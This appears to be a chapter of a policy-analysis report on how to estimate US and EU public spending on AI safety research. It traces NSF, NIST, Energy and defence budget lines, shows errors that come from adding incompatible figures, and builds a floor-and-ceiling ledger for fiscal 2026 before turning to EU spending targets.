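The NSF funds university research on AI safety but has no office like the centre. Congress funds the agency through six accounts, none of them specifically for AI. The largest provides about $7.2 billion for research in fiscal 2026. The agency's AI total comes from a table it prepared for its fiscal 2026 request, *Artificial Intelligence (AI)*. The amounts are in millions of dollars.

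| Directorate | 2024 plan | 2026 request | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computing | 342.18 | 284.54 | −57.64 |
| Engineering | 77.80 | 83.19 | +5.39 |
| Mathematics and physical sciences | 73.07 | 90.07 | +17.00 |
| Technology and partnerships | 72.23 | 72.23 | 0 |
| Education | 35.00 | 35.00 | 0 |
| Biology | 20.00 | 50.00 | +30.00 |
| Social and economic sciences | 12.42 | 15.00 | +2.58 |
| Geosciences, including polar research | 1.95 | 24.20 | +22.25 |
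| Integrative activities | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0 |
| **Total** | **635.65** | **655.23** | **+19.58** |

The total rises by 3 percent, but AI money in the computing directorate, where most narrow-sense safety research would be, falls by 17 percent. The largest increases go to biology and the geosciences, which are more likely to use AI as a tool. The request may therefore have made safety research less secure, which a reader who saw only the total could miss.

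In the NITRD crosscut, by contrast, the NSF's AI research falls by 37 percent between 2024 and the 2026 request. The NSF warns that its own amounts may overlap with other topics and programmes, but such overlap doesn't explain why one official source shows a rise and the other a steep cut. An analyst should use one series throughout.

Some entries in the NSF table also look more like targets than counts. The technology directorate's AI funding is identical in both years, although the directorate's total falls 43.4 percent, from $617.9 million to $350.0 million. The directorate's own chapter, NSF's *Directorate for Technology, Innovation and Partnerships (TIP)*, has no AI line to check this against. The fiscal 2027 request for AI across the agency is $655.2 million, the same as the year before. The House Science Committee notes that the NSF gave no 2026 estimate for comparison.

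None of the named safety programmes appears in the table. Safe Learning-Enabled Systems, which the NSF and two philanthropies began in 2023, would fall under computing if anywhere. In the text beside the table, the NSF lists "explainability and robustness of AI-based decision-making" among its subjects, but it doesn't mention the programme or give an amount for the subject.

The NSF planned the programme as two rounds of grants worth about $20 million in total, with the second call closing in early 2024. The programme dropped out of the government's activity list for fiscal 2025 and is also missing from the fiscal 2026 AI chapter. The most likely explanation is that the NSF made its planned grants and opened no third round. The programme's absence doesn't show that the research has stopped, since laboratories could still be drawing on those grants, or that the NSF has replaced the programme.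 Researchers can still propose similar work to the agency's general computing programmes, but nothing in the budget documents would identify it as safety research.

An analyst can estimate the spending by searching the NSF's award database for the programme's name, adding up the grants and reading the abstracts. The total overstates the federal cost because it includes the outside contribution. If the NSF awards $1 million for a project and the philanthropies supplied $400,000 of it, the award record shows $1 million, but taxpayers paid $600,000. For safety grants made under general programmes, the analyst has to search abstracts for terms such as "interpretability" and "alignment" and judge each result, since "alignment" is also used in genetics.

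### The Department of Energy

Congress funds the Department of Energy through a different bill, Energy and Water Development, so the search must be repeated with a different justification and different reports. The department's best-known AI money came instead from the One Big Beautiful Bill Act of 2025. According to the House Science Committee, the act gave the department $150 million to prepare scientific data for AI systems, and gave the nuclear weapons agency, the NNSA, $115 million to speed up its national security work with AI. An analyst who read only annual appropriations reports would miss both sums. Neither belongs in a safety total as described, because the money pays for using AI. The money the NNSA has requested for testing AI models for dangers is more relevant. Searching the NNSA's justifications for "testing", "evaluation" and "assurance" is a better way to find it than searching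 for "safety", which usually means something else in a nuclear weapons budget.

### Where searches go wrong

Agencies' wording changes with the administration. In its March 2026 slides, NIST (2026) listed five focus areas for the centre: the spread of AI through the economy, the adoption of American AI abroad, competition with China, secure deployment, and protection from adversaries. The word "safety" does not appear in the list. A search for it would turn up the institute's early years and then little or nothing, which could wrongly suggest that the office had closed. Searching for both of the office's names avoids this, as does searching for the work itself ("evaluation", "frontier models", "biological").

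Qualifying words get lost when people repeat a figure. *House Letter FY27 NIST CAISI Funding* (2026), an April 2026 letter from the centre's supporters in the House, asked for more money and said that Congress had appropriated $55 million for NIST's AI work, "with $10 million allocated" to the centre. The joint statement had made the first amount a minimum and the second a maximum. Figures from letters and press releases therefore need to be checked against the original text. The verb in the original text also matters. In its report on the fiscal 2027 bill, the House committee "encourages" the NSF to support research on AI's implications for society, according to *FY 2027 House CJS Appropriations Analysis* (2026) by COSSA, an association of social scientists. The sentence sets no amount, so it adds nothing to a total.

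People also mistake authorisations, which only permit later appropriations, for money. In June 2026 the House Science Committee advanced a bill that would put the centre into law and authorise its funding, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). The amounts authorised and appropriated can differ widely. Congress has authorised $18.9 billion for the NSF for fiscal 2027, but the President requested $4.0 billion. The House appropriations bill would provide $7 billion and the Senate's about $8.8 billion, according to Stand Up for Science Foundation's *Guardrails and Oversight in the Senate FY27 Appropriations Bills*.

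Budget lines end when officials rename or reorganise what they cover. For fiscal 2027, NIST replaced the old divisions of its research account with seven new budget programmes. This made AI easier to see, but the new figures can't be compared directly with those in earlier requests. A table near the end of the research account's chapter matches the old categories to the new ones, and is the best starting point for building a series. In the same year, the NSF merged its figures for advanced manufacturing and semiconductors and proposed abolishing its directorate for social and economic sciences. The Senate committee rejects the abolition, and the House committee doesn't mention it. If the directorate closed, its row in the AI table would end, and some broad-sense AI safety research on fairness or public trust might move to other directorates or stop.

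A programme missing from a budget request may still be funded. In its fiscal 2026 request, the NSF proposed cutting its climate programme under the US Global Change Research Program by 97 percent, to $25.2 million, and a year later it left the programme out of the request. A reader can't tell from the omission whether the amount is zero, the NSF has moved the work elsewhere, or it has only stopped reporting it. When a safety programme drops out in the same way, the analyst should record "not reported" for that year, and enter zero only after checking the award data or asking the agency.

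## Finding AI assurance and testing in the US defence research budget

The Defense Department, now also called the Department of War, accounts for about half of federal R&D. It has only two rows in the AI crosscut, one of them for DARPA, and neither is broken down by programme. The department's own budget papers sometimes give detail on individual programmes, but an analyst has to search them for terms other than "AI safety". The closest work goes by names such as assurance (producing evidence that a system will behave as intended), robustness, trustworthy autonomy, and test and evaluation.

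### How the papers are organised

Congress funds military research, development, test and evaluation (RDT&E) mainly through accounts for the Army, Navy, Air Force and Space Force, a small account for operational testing, and a "Defense-wide" account. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) lists DARPA, the Missile Defense Agency, the Office of the Secretary of Defense and 15 other bodies under the Defense-wide account. Each account consists of numbered units called program elements.

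The department also sorts the money into eight budget activities by how close the work is to use in the field. The amounts below, in billions of dollars, come from the Department of War's *RDT&E Programs (R-1)* (2026), the summary list for the fiscal 2027 request. The examples are hypothetical.

| Budget activity | Request | Part sought outside the yearly bills | AI assurance work that could fall here |
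|---|---|---|---|
| 6.1 Basic research | 2.1 | – | Theory of when a learning system's behaviour can be guaranteed |
| 6.2 Applied research | 6.1 | – | A new way to measure a model's reliability |
| 6.3 Advanced technology development | 17.4 | 0.5 | Trial of a monitoring tool on a driverless vehicle |
| 6.4 Advanced components and prototypes | 103.8 | 60.3 | Tests of a prototype drone |
| 6.5 System development and demonstration | 48.3 | 1.2 | Acceptance tests of a new aircraft's software |
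| 6.6 Management support | 13.6 | – | Test ranges and their staff |
| 6.7 Operational system development | 132.8 | 45.6 | Checks on an AI upgrade to a system in service |
| 6.8 Software pilot programmes | 2.0 | 0.1 | Evaluation of commercial AI tools |
| Golden Dome missile defence fund | 17.5 | 17.1 | – |
| **Total** | **343.7** | **124.9** | |

The department calls the first three activities its science and technology budget, which comes to $25.7 billion, or 7 percent of the request. Most research on general methods for making AI reliable should be there.

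A program element's number includes codes for the type of work and the organization responsible for it. In 0602025E, 06 stands for research and development, 02 for applied research and E for DARPA. Numbers ending in D8Z belong to the Office of the Secretary. The second pair of digits does not always match the budget activity, so it is safer to use the list's separate activity column. For example, a $1.2 billion element for test facilities begins with 0604, but the department funds it under activity 6.6.

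The R-1 lists each element on one line without a description. Each element's R-2 exhibit describes it and divides its money among projects. The R-2A exhibits describe each project and often give a yearly amount for a single programme. The Department of War publishes these exhibits in justification books, and the table of volumes in its *Fiscal Year (FY) 2027 Budget Estimates* (2026) lists DARPA in Volume 1 of the five Defense-wide books.

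An older exhibit shows why the lower levels matter. DARPA's *Defense Research Sciences* (2019) spends 45 pages on one element, for which the agency requested $432.3 million in fiscal 2020. The mathematics and computer science project accounted for $220.8 million of that. An analyst who counted the whole element as computing research would have overstated the computing total by nearly a factor of two, before trying to separate out AI.

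The exhibits also forecast spending several years ahead, but these forecasts can be badly wrong. In March 2023, the Office of the Secretary of Defense's *Test and Evaluation Science and Technology* (2023) projected $250.2 million for that element in fiscal 2027. The request for 2027 is $3,834.1 million, about 15 times as much.

### Searching the titles

A search of the R-1 takes a few minutes and finds very little. The table lists the matches for seven search words among the Defense-wide lines with a fiscal 2027 request, in millions of dollars.

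| Search word | Lines found | Request | Relevance |
|---|---|---|---|
| artificial intelligence | Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Officer | 11.2 | Possible |
| AI | Acquisition Integration and Interoperability (AI2) | 668.6 | None; the abbreviation is a coincidence |
| assured | Trusted & Assured Microelectronics (two lines) | 207.9 | Computer chips |
| robust | Robust Infrastructure and Access | 155.6 | Cyber Command's infrastructure |
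| safety | Safety Program Management; Aviation Safety Technologies | 3.1 | Missile defence and aircraft |
| autonomous | Defense Autonomous Warfare Group | 54,599.7 | Possible, for an unknown part |
| trustworthy | None | – | – |

The Defense Autonomous Warfare Group's line is about $55 billion, or 16 percent of the whole RDT&E request, up from $225.9 million in 2026. Some of the money may well pay for work on keeping autonomous weapons under control, but the line's title doesn't show how much. Even one-thousandth of it would be about $55 million, twice what NIST has requested for the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. Counting the whole line would make every other figure in a safety estimate irrelevant.

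Titles can also disappear. The Army had three elements with "Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning" in their titles, one each for basic research, applied research and advanced technology. Together they received $68.2 million for 2026, but the Army requests nothing for them in 2027. The R-1 doesn't show whether the work has ended or continues inside other elements, so the analyst has to look for the old projects in the Army's new exhibits.

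### A DARPA programme on robust AI

DARPA's element titles don't help locate this work, so a search should start with its programme announcements. In a 2026 call for proposals, DARPA's Information Processing Techniques Office asks for "assured" AI and for ways to reduce misalignment between what machines do and what people want. Two programmes come close to the narrow sense of safety. AI Quantified looks for mathematical ways to establish what an AI system can and cannot do. SABER, short for Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness, develops ways to assess how vulnerable the military's deployed AI systems are.

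Until fiscal 2025, the natural place to look was program element 0602303E, which received $353.0 million that year. According to HigherGov's *Information & Communications Technology*, a summary by a company that republishes budget data, the element covered the measurement of generative AI, the robustness of battlefield AI and trustworthy autonomy. It also covered unrelated computing and communications projects, so its total did not measure spending on AI safety alone.

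For fiscal 2026 DARPA requested nothing under that number. The agency had reorganised its whole budget, replacing 13 research elements with eight new ones and moving many efforts. Its basic research went into 0601122E, which HigherGov's *Emerging Opportunities* describes as a merger of earlier elements. Anyone following only the old element from 2025 to 2026 would see funding for AI robustness research fall to zero, although the programmes continued.

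For 2027, seven research elements remain, with titles such as "Warfighting Performance" and "Making, Maintaining, Supply Chain and Logistics". The latter is the largest, at $1,624.5 million. The analyst should therefore search all of Volume 1 for "SABER", "AI Quantified", "assured" and "robustness", read the text around each result, and copy the programme's 2027 amount. If DARPA gives an amount only for a group of programmes, the analyst should enter "not separately reported" and give the group's amount as an upper limit.

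Contract announcements give a lower bound on a programme's funding. In February 2026 DARPA awarded BAE Systems $3.9 million for SABER, according to Military & Aerospace Electronics' *BAE Systems to help defend military artificial intelligence (AI) from data poisoning* (2026). The programme's total may be higher, since other contractors may also be working on it. A contract can run for several years, so the analyst shouldn't count the full $3.9 million as 2026 spending.

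In the AI crosscut, DARPA requested $241.8 million for all its AI research in 2026, which is a rough ceiling on its request for AI assurance and testing. The ceiling is rough because DARPA may report work on attacks against AI as cybersecurity, which the figure excludes.

### The department's AI office and its test centre

Two offices do AI testing that is not tied to one weapon. The Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO) is the department's central AI office, and the Test Resource Management Center looks after test ranges and pays for new testing technology. The table lists the elements an analyst would check first, with amounts in millions of dollars. The one-off money comes from the One Big Beautiful Bill Act of 2025.

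| Element | 2025 actual | 2026 regular | 2026 one-off | 2027 request |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0604123D8Z CDAO demonstration and validation | 330.3 | 9.1 | 5.0 | 11.2 |
| 0604133D8Z Alpha-1 Development Activities | 48.5 | 395.9 | 250.0 | 1,469.8 |
| 0608140D8Z Enterprise Platforms and Capabilities | – | 387.2 | – | 481.8 |
| 0603941D8Z Test & Evaluation Science & Technology | 304.6 | 961.1 | 713.0 | 3,834.1 |
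| 0604940D8Z Central Test and Evaluation Investment | 803.8 | 807.5 | – | 1,153.8 |
| 0605100D8Z Joint Mission Environment Test Capability | 192.3 | 189.7 | 250.0 | 234.7 |

Three elements carried the AI office's name in 2025 and received $349.5 million between them. Only one is left, so a search by name would suggest that the office has lost 97 percent of its research money. But Alpha-1 grew and a new software element appeared at the same time, which suggests that the department moved much of the work. The titles alone can't confirm this, so an analyst has to find the office's 2025 projects in the older exhibits and then look for them under the other numbers. Searching the text for tests of AI models, as opposed to data platforms and office software, is worthwhile only after that.

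The difficulty with the test centre is the size of its three elements, which rise from $1.3 billion in 2025 to $5.2 billion in the 2027 request and fund testing of every kind. The 2023 exhibit for Test & Evaluation Science & Technology is 34 pages long and includes a project for nuclear testing. The right amount is the one the exhibit gives for technology to test autonomous or AI-enabled systems. If that were $60 million in 2027, the analyst would record $60 million, or 1.6 percent of the element, and read on to see how much funds new methods and how much funds equipment at the ranges.

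The 2027 request for the Joint Mission Environment Test Capability is 47 percent lower than its 2026 total but 24 percent higher than its regular 2026 appropriation. The second comparison is the better guide to the department's plans, because the 2026 total includes $250.0 million in one-off funding outside the yearly budget.

### Testing a weapon that contains AI

The largest error an analyst could make is to count ordinary weapons testing as AI safety research. Suppose the Army spends $50 million testing a drone that uses AI to recognise targets. Of this, $47 million pays for aircraft, ammunition, range time and staff to check that the drone meets its specification. The other $3 million pays researchers to work out how to predict when any image-recognition system will fail in bad weather. Only the $3 million is AI safety research in the narrow sense, because it funds new knowledge about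 how AI fails. The rest is product testing, much like running an established test on a new language model.

If an exhibit describes both parts in one paragraph with one amount, the analyst has to either leave out the $3 million or guess a share, and should say which they did.

Some test budgets contain no AI safety research. The Department of Defense's *Operational Test and Evaluation (OT&E)* (2024) devotes seven pages to an element of the operational test office, which checks whether weapons work under realistic conditions. The office's whole account falls from $348.7 million in 2025 to $112.4 million in the 2027 request. The Congressional Research Service reports that in May 2025 the Secretary of Defense ordered the office cut to 30 civilian staff and 15 military personnel. Fewer independent testers may well matter for the safety of weapons that use AI. But the cut doesn't reduce AI safety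 research, so counting the account as such research would wrongly show a fall of $236 million.

### Work that federal statistics leave out

The government counts only part of RDT&E as research and development. OMB's definition of development, narrowed in 2016, excludes budget activities 6.7 and 6.8. Activity 6.7 funds upgrades to systems already in service or approved for full production. Activity 6.8 covers software, including software that the department buys ready-made.

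NCSES's *Department of Defense, total obligational authority for research, development, test, and evaluation* gives $148.1 billion of RDT&E for fiscal 2024, of which only $96.7 billion counts as R&D. For the 2026 request, the figures are $141.2 billion and $86.0 billion. Under the same rule, about $134.7 billion of the 2027 request, or 39 percent, would not count as R&D.

A defence project on AI assurance can be in the department's research budget but missing from federal research statistics. Money for developing a method to monitor an AI system counts as R&D if the system is on a new aircraft, under 6.5, but not if it is on an aircraft already in service, under 6.7. Reclassification can also remove work from the statistics. The AI office's old element was under 6.5, while Enterprise Platforms and Capabilities is under 6.8, so any work that moved from one to the other stopped counting as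 R&D, even if the same people went on doing it.

This matters most when an analyst calculates a percentage. For fiscal 2026, the department has three official totals. The Congressional Research Service puts requested RDT&E at $143.2 billion. OMB's figure for R&D is $112.9 billion, including $37.1 billion from the one-off law. The NCSES figure is $86.0 billion. A hypothetical $50 million of assurance research would be 0.03, 0.04 or 0.06 percent of the total. If any of the $50 million came from activity 6.7, the percentages based on the two smaller totals would be inconsistent, because those totals exclude 6.7.

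### Secret programmes and one-off laws

Classified programmes account for $58.7 billion of the 2027 request, or 17 percent, up from $35.3 billion in 2025. In the R-1 they appear as lines called "Classified Programs", all numbered 999999999, so their contents cannot be searched.

Leaving out those lines does not remove all the secret work, because some of it is inside ordinary elements. DARPA's largest advanced technology element, 0603467E, had $1,733.5 million in the 2026 request, of which $974.0 million was for one project, DAT-06, according to Forecast International's *DARPA's Advanced Technology Development and Commercialization* (2026). HigherGov's *DARPA Advanced Technology Development* explains that the project pays for classified programmes with no public description. More than half of an apparently open element was therefore secret. Some of that work could be research on AI assurance,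 so any total from public documents is a minimum for the department as a whole, though it may still be too high for the programmes it covers.

Money from one-off laws is hard to trace for a different reason. The 2025 act gave the department $156.2 billion, available until September 2029, including $250 million for "the advancement of the artificial intelligence ecosystem". The department sent Congress a spending plan but classified the details. The R-1 of April 2026 has a column for that law, which breaks down $65.5 billion of RDT&E by element. But at least three elements have exactly $250.0 million in that column: Alpha-1, the joint test capability and one at DARPA, so the amount alone doesn't show which, if any, received the AI money.

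For 2027 the department wants to repeat the approach on a larger scale. It requests $350.0 billion of mandatory money, which Congress provides in a separate law outside the yearly appropriations (Department of War, 2026). Of this, $124.9 billion is for RDT&E, including all but $1 billion of the Autonomous Warfare Group's line. The Congressional Research Service's *FY2027 Defense Budget* (2026) lists AI among the purposes of the mandatory request, alongside drones and missile defence. An estimate should list this money separately, since Congress can pass the yearly defence bill in full without providing any of it.

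The department can move even regular appropriations after Congress has granted them. The joint explanatory statement for fiscal 2026 sets a $15 million threshold for reprogramming research money, below which the department generally needs no prior approval. It could therefore start or end a programme of SABER's apparent size without any change in the published budget. During the government shutdown of October 2025, the department reportedly used $8 billion of fiscal 2025 research money to pay troops, and the Congressional Research Service could not tell which research accounts it came from.

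### Whether military assurance belongs in a safety total

The case for including this research is that the narrow sense of AI safety covers work to prevent serious malfunctions, such as an autonomous weapon attacking the wrong people. The technical problems are also the same as in civilian research. DARPA started AI Quantified because nobody has methods for guaranteeing what an AI system can do or when it will fail, and hospitals and power companies need the same methods. Proving limits on a model's errors is the same work whether DARPA or NSF funds it. Leaving out defence grants would make a country that funds such work through its military look less interested in safety than it is.

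Opponents can reply that the main aim of this research is a weapon that works. SABER's full name refers to effectiveness on the battlefield, and knowledge of how military AI fails can also help a country defeat an enemy's systems. More reliable weapons may not reduce harm overall, because commanders are likely to use a weapon more widely once they trust it. Secrecy is another objection. Classified research can meet the OECD's definition of R&D, but people who quote a safety total usually assume it covers research that AI developers in general can use.

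The disagreement depends on whether research is classified by the funder's aim or its own. The OECD classifies by the funder's primary objective, which makes almost everything here defence. Classifying by the research's own aim would make a good deal of it safety. This second approach fits the narrow definition better, since that definition concerns what the work is meant to prevent and doesn't mention who pays. But it only justifies including research whose results would apply to AI systems outside the military. Tools for assessing one kind of battlefield system are a borderline case.

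An analyst can deal with borderline spending by publishing separate amounts. Suppose the exhibits yield $20 million for general methods, $30 million for assessing battlefield AI and $400 million for trials of particular weapons. A reader who excludes all military work would count none of this, one who accepts general methods would count $20 million, and one who accepts all assurance research would count $50 million. None of them has a good reason to count the $400 million.

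One new programme will test this approach. In June 2026 DARPA's *AI Forge* (2026) announced a research programme with the NSF, in close collaboration with the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. It appears to be the defence-led programme on interpretability, control and robustness that the administration promised in its AI Action Plan. DARPA's stated reason is that companies neglect AI problems that matter for national security but have no immediate commercial use. Much of the work may be general enough to count under either view. But the partners may pay for it from their own budgets, and the same project could then appear in DARPA's exhibits, the NSF's award database and NIST's justification. An analyst can avoid double counting by adding up what each agency itself contributes and leaving out any total given for the whole programme.

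## Adding the US figures into a range

The budget papers of NIST, the NSF and the Defense Department contain about a dozen amounts that bear on AI safety, and a careless analyst can combine them into very different totals. An analyst might add NIST's AI funding for fiscal 2026 ($56.0 million), the part of it for the Center for AI Standards and Innovation ($11.0 million), the 2027 request for the centre as Gates and Szakal of NIST give it ($28 million), and DARPA's SABER contract for testing battlefield AI ($3.9 million). The defensible total from these four amounts is $11.0 million, but adding them all gives $98.9 million. Official documents alone would then seem to support a claim that the United States spends "nearly $100 million a year on AI safety".

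### Rules for adding lines

Amounts added together should cover the same fiscal year, come from the same stage of the budget process, and be based on the same definition of AI safety. The analyst should count each dollar only once and record the document, page and exact wording behind each amount.

The sum of $98.9 million breaks most of these rules. The $28 million ($27 million in NIST's budget justification) is a request for a different year and includes the centre's existing $11 million. The $3.9 million is an award that DARPA may pay out over several years. The $56.0 million covers all of NIST's AI work, much of which is safety research only in the broad sense, and also includes the $11.0 million.

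The rule about stages is hardest to keep for fiscal 2026. For that year, NIST requested $618.0 million for its laboratory programmes and described AI as one of eight priorities, but gave no amount for AI or for the centre. A ledger of requests alone would therefore have no named safety line, and the right entry for the centre would be "not reported". The enacted stage has an amount for the centre but no federal AI total, because NITRD gives only the President's request for 2026. Anyone comparing a safety figure with a total for 2026 has to mix stages, and should label each amount with its stage. Fiscal 2027 should allow a cleaner comparison, since the request for the centre is public and NITRD's next edition should contain the AI request for the same year.

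### One programme in several tables

The National AI Research Institutes show how the same dollar can appear in several official tables. Agencies requested $72.3 million for the institutes for fiscal 2025. The amounts below, in millions of dollars, come from NITRD.

| Agency | 2023 actual | 2024 enacted | 2025 request |
|---|---|---|---|
| NSF | 64.4 | 52.3 | 61.9 |
| Agriculture | 40.0 | 8.0 | 4.0 |
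| Education | 2.2 | 4.4 | 4.4 |
| Defense | 7.2 | 3.0 | 2.0 |
| NIST | 4.7 | 1.3 | – |
| **Total** | **118.5** | **69.0** | **72.3** |

The institutes have no budget of their own, because each agency pays its share from its own funds. The NSF's $61.9 million is therefore also part of its AI research, and an analyst who lists that research and then adds $72.3 million for the institutes counts $61.9 million twice. Leaving the institutes out avoids this, but omits the other agencies' $10.4 million unless the list includes those agencies' AI research. The simplest solution is to add up only agencies or only programmes.

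The table may also be incomplete. NITRD's *FY2025 National Artificial Intelligence Research Institutes* (2024) describes all 25 institutes and names the Department of Homeland Security as a funder of four, but the table has no amount for that department. Several institutes also receive money from companies, including Intel, IBM and Google, and an analyst has to subtract this from any award total before counting the total as federal spending.

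Multi-year awards distort comparisons between years. The Agriculture Department's figure fell from $40.0 million in 2023 to $4.0 million in 2025. In 2023 the department gave $8.0 million to each of its five institutes. In 2024 it planned $4.0 million for each of two, and for 2025 it requested money for only one. NITRD still describes all five, so the most likely explanation is that the department pays for several years of work at once. The department accounts for about two thirds of the fall in the total between 2023 and 2024. Its three-year average, $17.3 million, is a better guide to its effort than any single year, though it mixes final, enacted and requested amounts.

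Announcements cause the same problem. The NSF announced $100 million for five institutes and a central hub, in partnership with Capital One and Intel. That sum includes company money and probably covers several years. None of it belongs in a ledger until the analyst has looked up the awards and found the federal share for each year.

Very little of the institutes' money goes to safety research, although an official could present the whole $72.3 million as safety funding because the law behind the institutes requires each one to address the ethical, societal, safety and security implications of AI. Their subjects include crop breeding, online teaching and chemical synthesis, and only two have "trustworthy AI" in their names. One, led by the University of Maryland and funded by the NSF and NIST, studies what trust in AI requires in law and society, and the other works on the reliability of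 AI in weather forecasting. Both fit the broad sense of safety, but neither clearly fits the narrow one. NITRD publishes amounts by institute only for the Agriculture Department's five, so the amounts for these two have to come from the NSF's award database.

### A ledger for fiscal 2026

This ledger separates amounts of different quality into four columns. It uses the narrow sense of AI safety and includes lines from agency budgets, the defence papers and the AI crosscut. Amounts are in millions of dollars, with E for enacted and R for requested.

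| Agency | Named safety lines (the floor) | Safety work in unknown proportion | Ruled out | Cannot be seen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NIST | Center for AI Standards and Innovation, 11.0 E | Rest of the AI line, 45.0 E | Increase sought for 2027, 16.1 R | – |
| NSF | – | AI research, 516.7 R | The NSF's own AI total, 655.2 R; AI institutes as a separate line | – |
| Energy, with the NNSA | – | AI research, 530.9 R | One-off money for using AI, 265.0 E | Classified work |
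| Homeland Security | – | AI research, 43.6 R | – | – |
| DARPA | – | AI research, 241.8 R | SABER contract, 3.9 (award) | Project DAT-06, 974.0 R |
| Rest of Defense | – | AI research, 394.3 R; three test-centre elements, 1,958.3 E | Operational test office, 336.1 E | Classified programmes |
| NIH | – | AI research other than large datasets, 425.0 R | AI share of large-dataset work, 323.2 R | – |
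| Other civilian agencies | – | AI research, 293.2 R | – | – |
| IARPA and the National Security Agency | – | – | – | All their AI research |

The requests for AI research come from NITRD's 2026 edition, and the two enacted NIST amounts come from NIST's 2027 budget justification. The test office's amount comes from the Department of War's *FY 2027 President's Budget* (2026), and the DAT-06 amount comes from Forecast International.

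Only one line qualifies for the first column. The NSF's Safe Learning-Enabled Systems programme would also have qualified in 2023 or 2024, but its last known call for proposals closed in early 2024. DARPA's AI Quantified and the AI Forge programme that DARPA is developing with the NSF may well belong in that column, but neither has a published amount for 2026.

The second column should not be added up, because the three test-centre elements mostly pay for work unrelated to AI. The Defense Department may also report part of them to the crosscut, in which case the $394.3 million already includes those dollars. The column lists places to look for more safety research.

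The range leaves out the NSF's total of $655.2 million because it would count much the same research twice, the Energy Department's one-time funding because it is for applying AI, and the operational test office because it checks finished weapons. The SABER contract is probably safety research, but DARPA's budget already covers it. Writing the reason beside each excluded line lets a reader who disagrees add it back.

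The amounts in the last column could be large. If 1 percent of DAT-06, a DARPA project that pays for classified programmes, went to research on making AI controllable, that $9.7 million would nearly double the floor. No public information suggests that it does or rules it out. IARPA has no row in the crosscut, and NITRD does not list the National Security Agency among the agencies that make up the Defense Department's total.

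### Floor and ceiling

The floor of $11.0 million is 0.6 percent of the $1,834.0 million requested for the AI component area, and 0.4 percent of the $2,822.8 million requested for all federal AI research. The first percentage is the better comparison with research on AI itself.

The $11.0 million floor is slightly uncertain because it counts the centre's whole budget, and the centre also does work other than safety research. If half the budget went on that other work, the centre would account for $5.5 million of safety research. The whole government still probably spends at least $11.0 million on safety research, because the NSF and DARPA fund researchers who work on the same problems, and the floor includes none of that money.

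The $2,822.8 million is not a strict ceiling either, mainly because it is a request that Congress largely did not follow. According to the Congressional Research Service, regular appropriations for research at the Defense Department, the NIH, NASA, the NSF and the Energy Department ended within 3 percent of their 2025 levels. These five account for more than four fifths of the AI total, so the 2025 estimate of $4,191.3 million is probably closer to actual 2026 funding than the 2026 request. The floor is 0.3 percent of that estimate.

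Agencies also leave some AI research out of the total. The NSF's own figure for its 2026 AI request is $138.5 million higher than the one in the crosscut. If the NSF's count is right, the federal total is too low by that amount, even without counting classified work.

A range from $11 million to $2.8 billion is too wide to be much use, and the true figure is surely near the bottom. An analyst can narrow it by sampling. Suppose they read the abstracts of 100 randomly chosen recent NSF grants for AI research and find four whose main aim is safety in the narrow sense. If the grants are of similar size and the 2026 mix is the same, the best estimate is 4 percent of $516.7 million, or about $21 million. The 95 percent confidence interval runs from about 1 to 10 percent, or $6 million to $51 million. Finding 16 in a sample of 400 would narrow this to roughly $12 million to $33 million. Two people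 should classify the abstracts independently, since disagreement about what counts as safety can easily exceed the sampling error. The result is an estimate, so it should be listed beside the floor rather than included in it.

### Switching to the broad sense

The broad sense adds NIST's other $45.0 million to the floor, because much of that work consists of measuring and testing AI and writing guidelines for trustworthy systems. This raises the floor to $56.0 million, about five times the narrow figure, with no change in spending. The new floor equals 3.1 percent of the AI area and 2.0 percent of the AI total.

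This floor is less certain than the narrow one because NIST's AI programme also includes "stakeholder engagement", which is not research. Someone who counts only work explicitly aimed at trustworthiness would also include less of the $45.0 million.

The NIH's work on large datasets also moves from the lines ruled out to the lines with an unknown share of safety research. NITRD's description of that area includes differential privacy, a technique for publishing results from a dataset without exposing the people in it. Privacy research counts as safety research in the broad sense, but the budget figures don't separate it from the rest of the $323.2 million.

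### Reporting the result

A sentence for publication could read as follows.

Public US budget documents for fiscal 2026 show $11.0 million for AI safety research in the narrow sense. All of it is enacted funding for NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which also does other work. This equals 0.6 percent of the $1,834.0 million the President requested for research mainly about AI. Actual spending on safety research is probably higher, because other agencies do not report theirs separately.

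If an editor changes "identify" to "spends", the sentence becomes false because it presents the floor as the whole amount. An analyst who expects a newspaper to shorten the sentence can offer a shorter one instead: "The US government publishes an amount for only one AI safety office, $11 million in fiscal 2026, and its public budgets do not show how much more it spends." This version leaves out the percentage, which is the part people are most likely to repeat without its qualifications.

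## Checking what EU programmes report about AI spending

An analyst estimating US spending on AI safety has to add up individual budget lines. For the European Union, the analyst can start from overall targets for AI spending, which the European Commission set in its 2018 Coordinated Plan on Artificial Intelligence and kept when it revised the plan in 2021. None of these targets reserves money for safety, and the Commission, which manages the EU's research programmes, has had trouble measuring even total AI spending.

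### What the targets contain

The European Court of Auditors' *Ambiția UE în ceea ce privește inteligența artificială* (2024), an audit of the EU's AI policy, sets out four spending targets.

| Target | Period | Source of the money | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| €20 billion in total | 2018–2020 | Public and private | AI research and the adoption of AI |
| €20 billion a year | The following decade | Public and private | AI research and the adoption of AI |
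| €1.5 billion in total | 2018–2020 | EU budget | Research and innovation under Horizon 2020, the research programme of the time |
| €1 billion a year | 2021–2027 | EU budget | Research under Horizon Europe; infrastructure under the Digital Europe programme |

The EU's €1 billion is a twentieth of the yearly target, and the rest has to come from national governments and companies. The Commission did not specify how much each should pay or how to measure the total, and the auditors found no documented assessment behind the figure. The target's meaning has also shifted. The auditors describe it as €20 billion in each year of the decade, but the European Commission's *New OECD-EC Report*, a notice about a study of the plan, describes it as at least €20 billion a year by 2030. If total investment were €12 billion in 2025, the EU would miss the first target but could still meet the second.

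The €1 billion a year is clearer, but much of it isn't for research. Digital Europe pays for shared data collections, supercomputers, a library of algorithms and facilities where companies can test AI products. Other EU programmes, such as the regional development funds and the pandemic recovery fund, can also pay for AI but have no AI target.

The plans do not specify which kinds of AI research should get the extra money, so the Commission could meet both targets without funding any safety research. The auditors contrast this lack of detail with the US strategic plans, which describe research priorities in detail.

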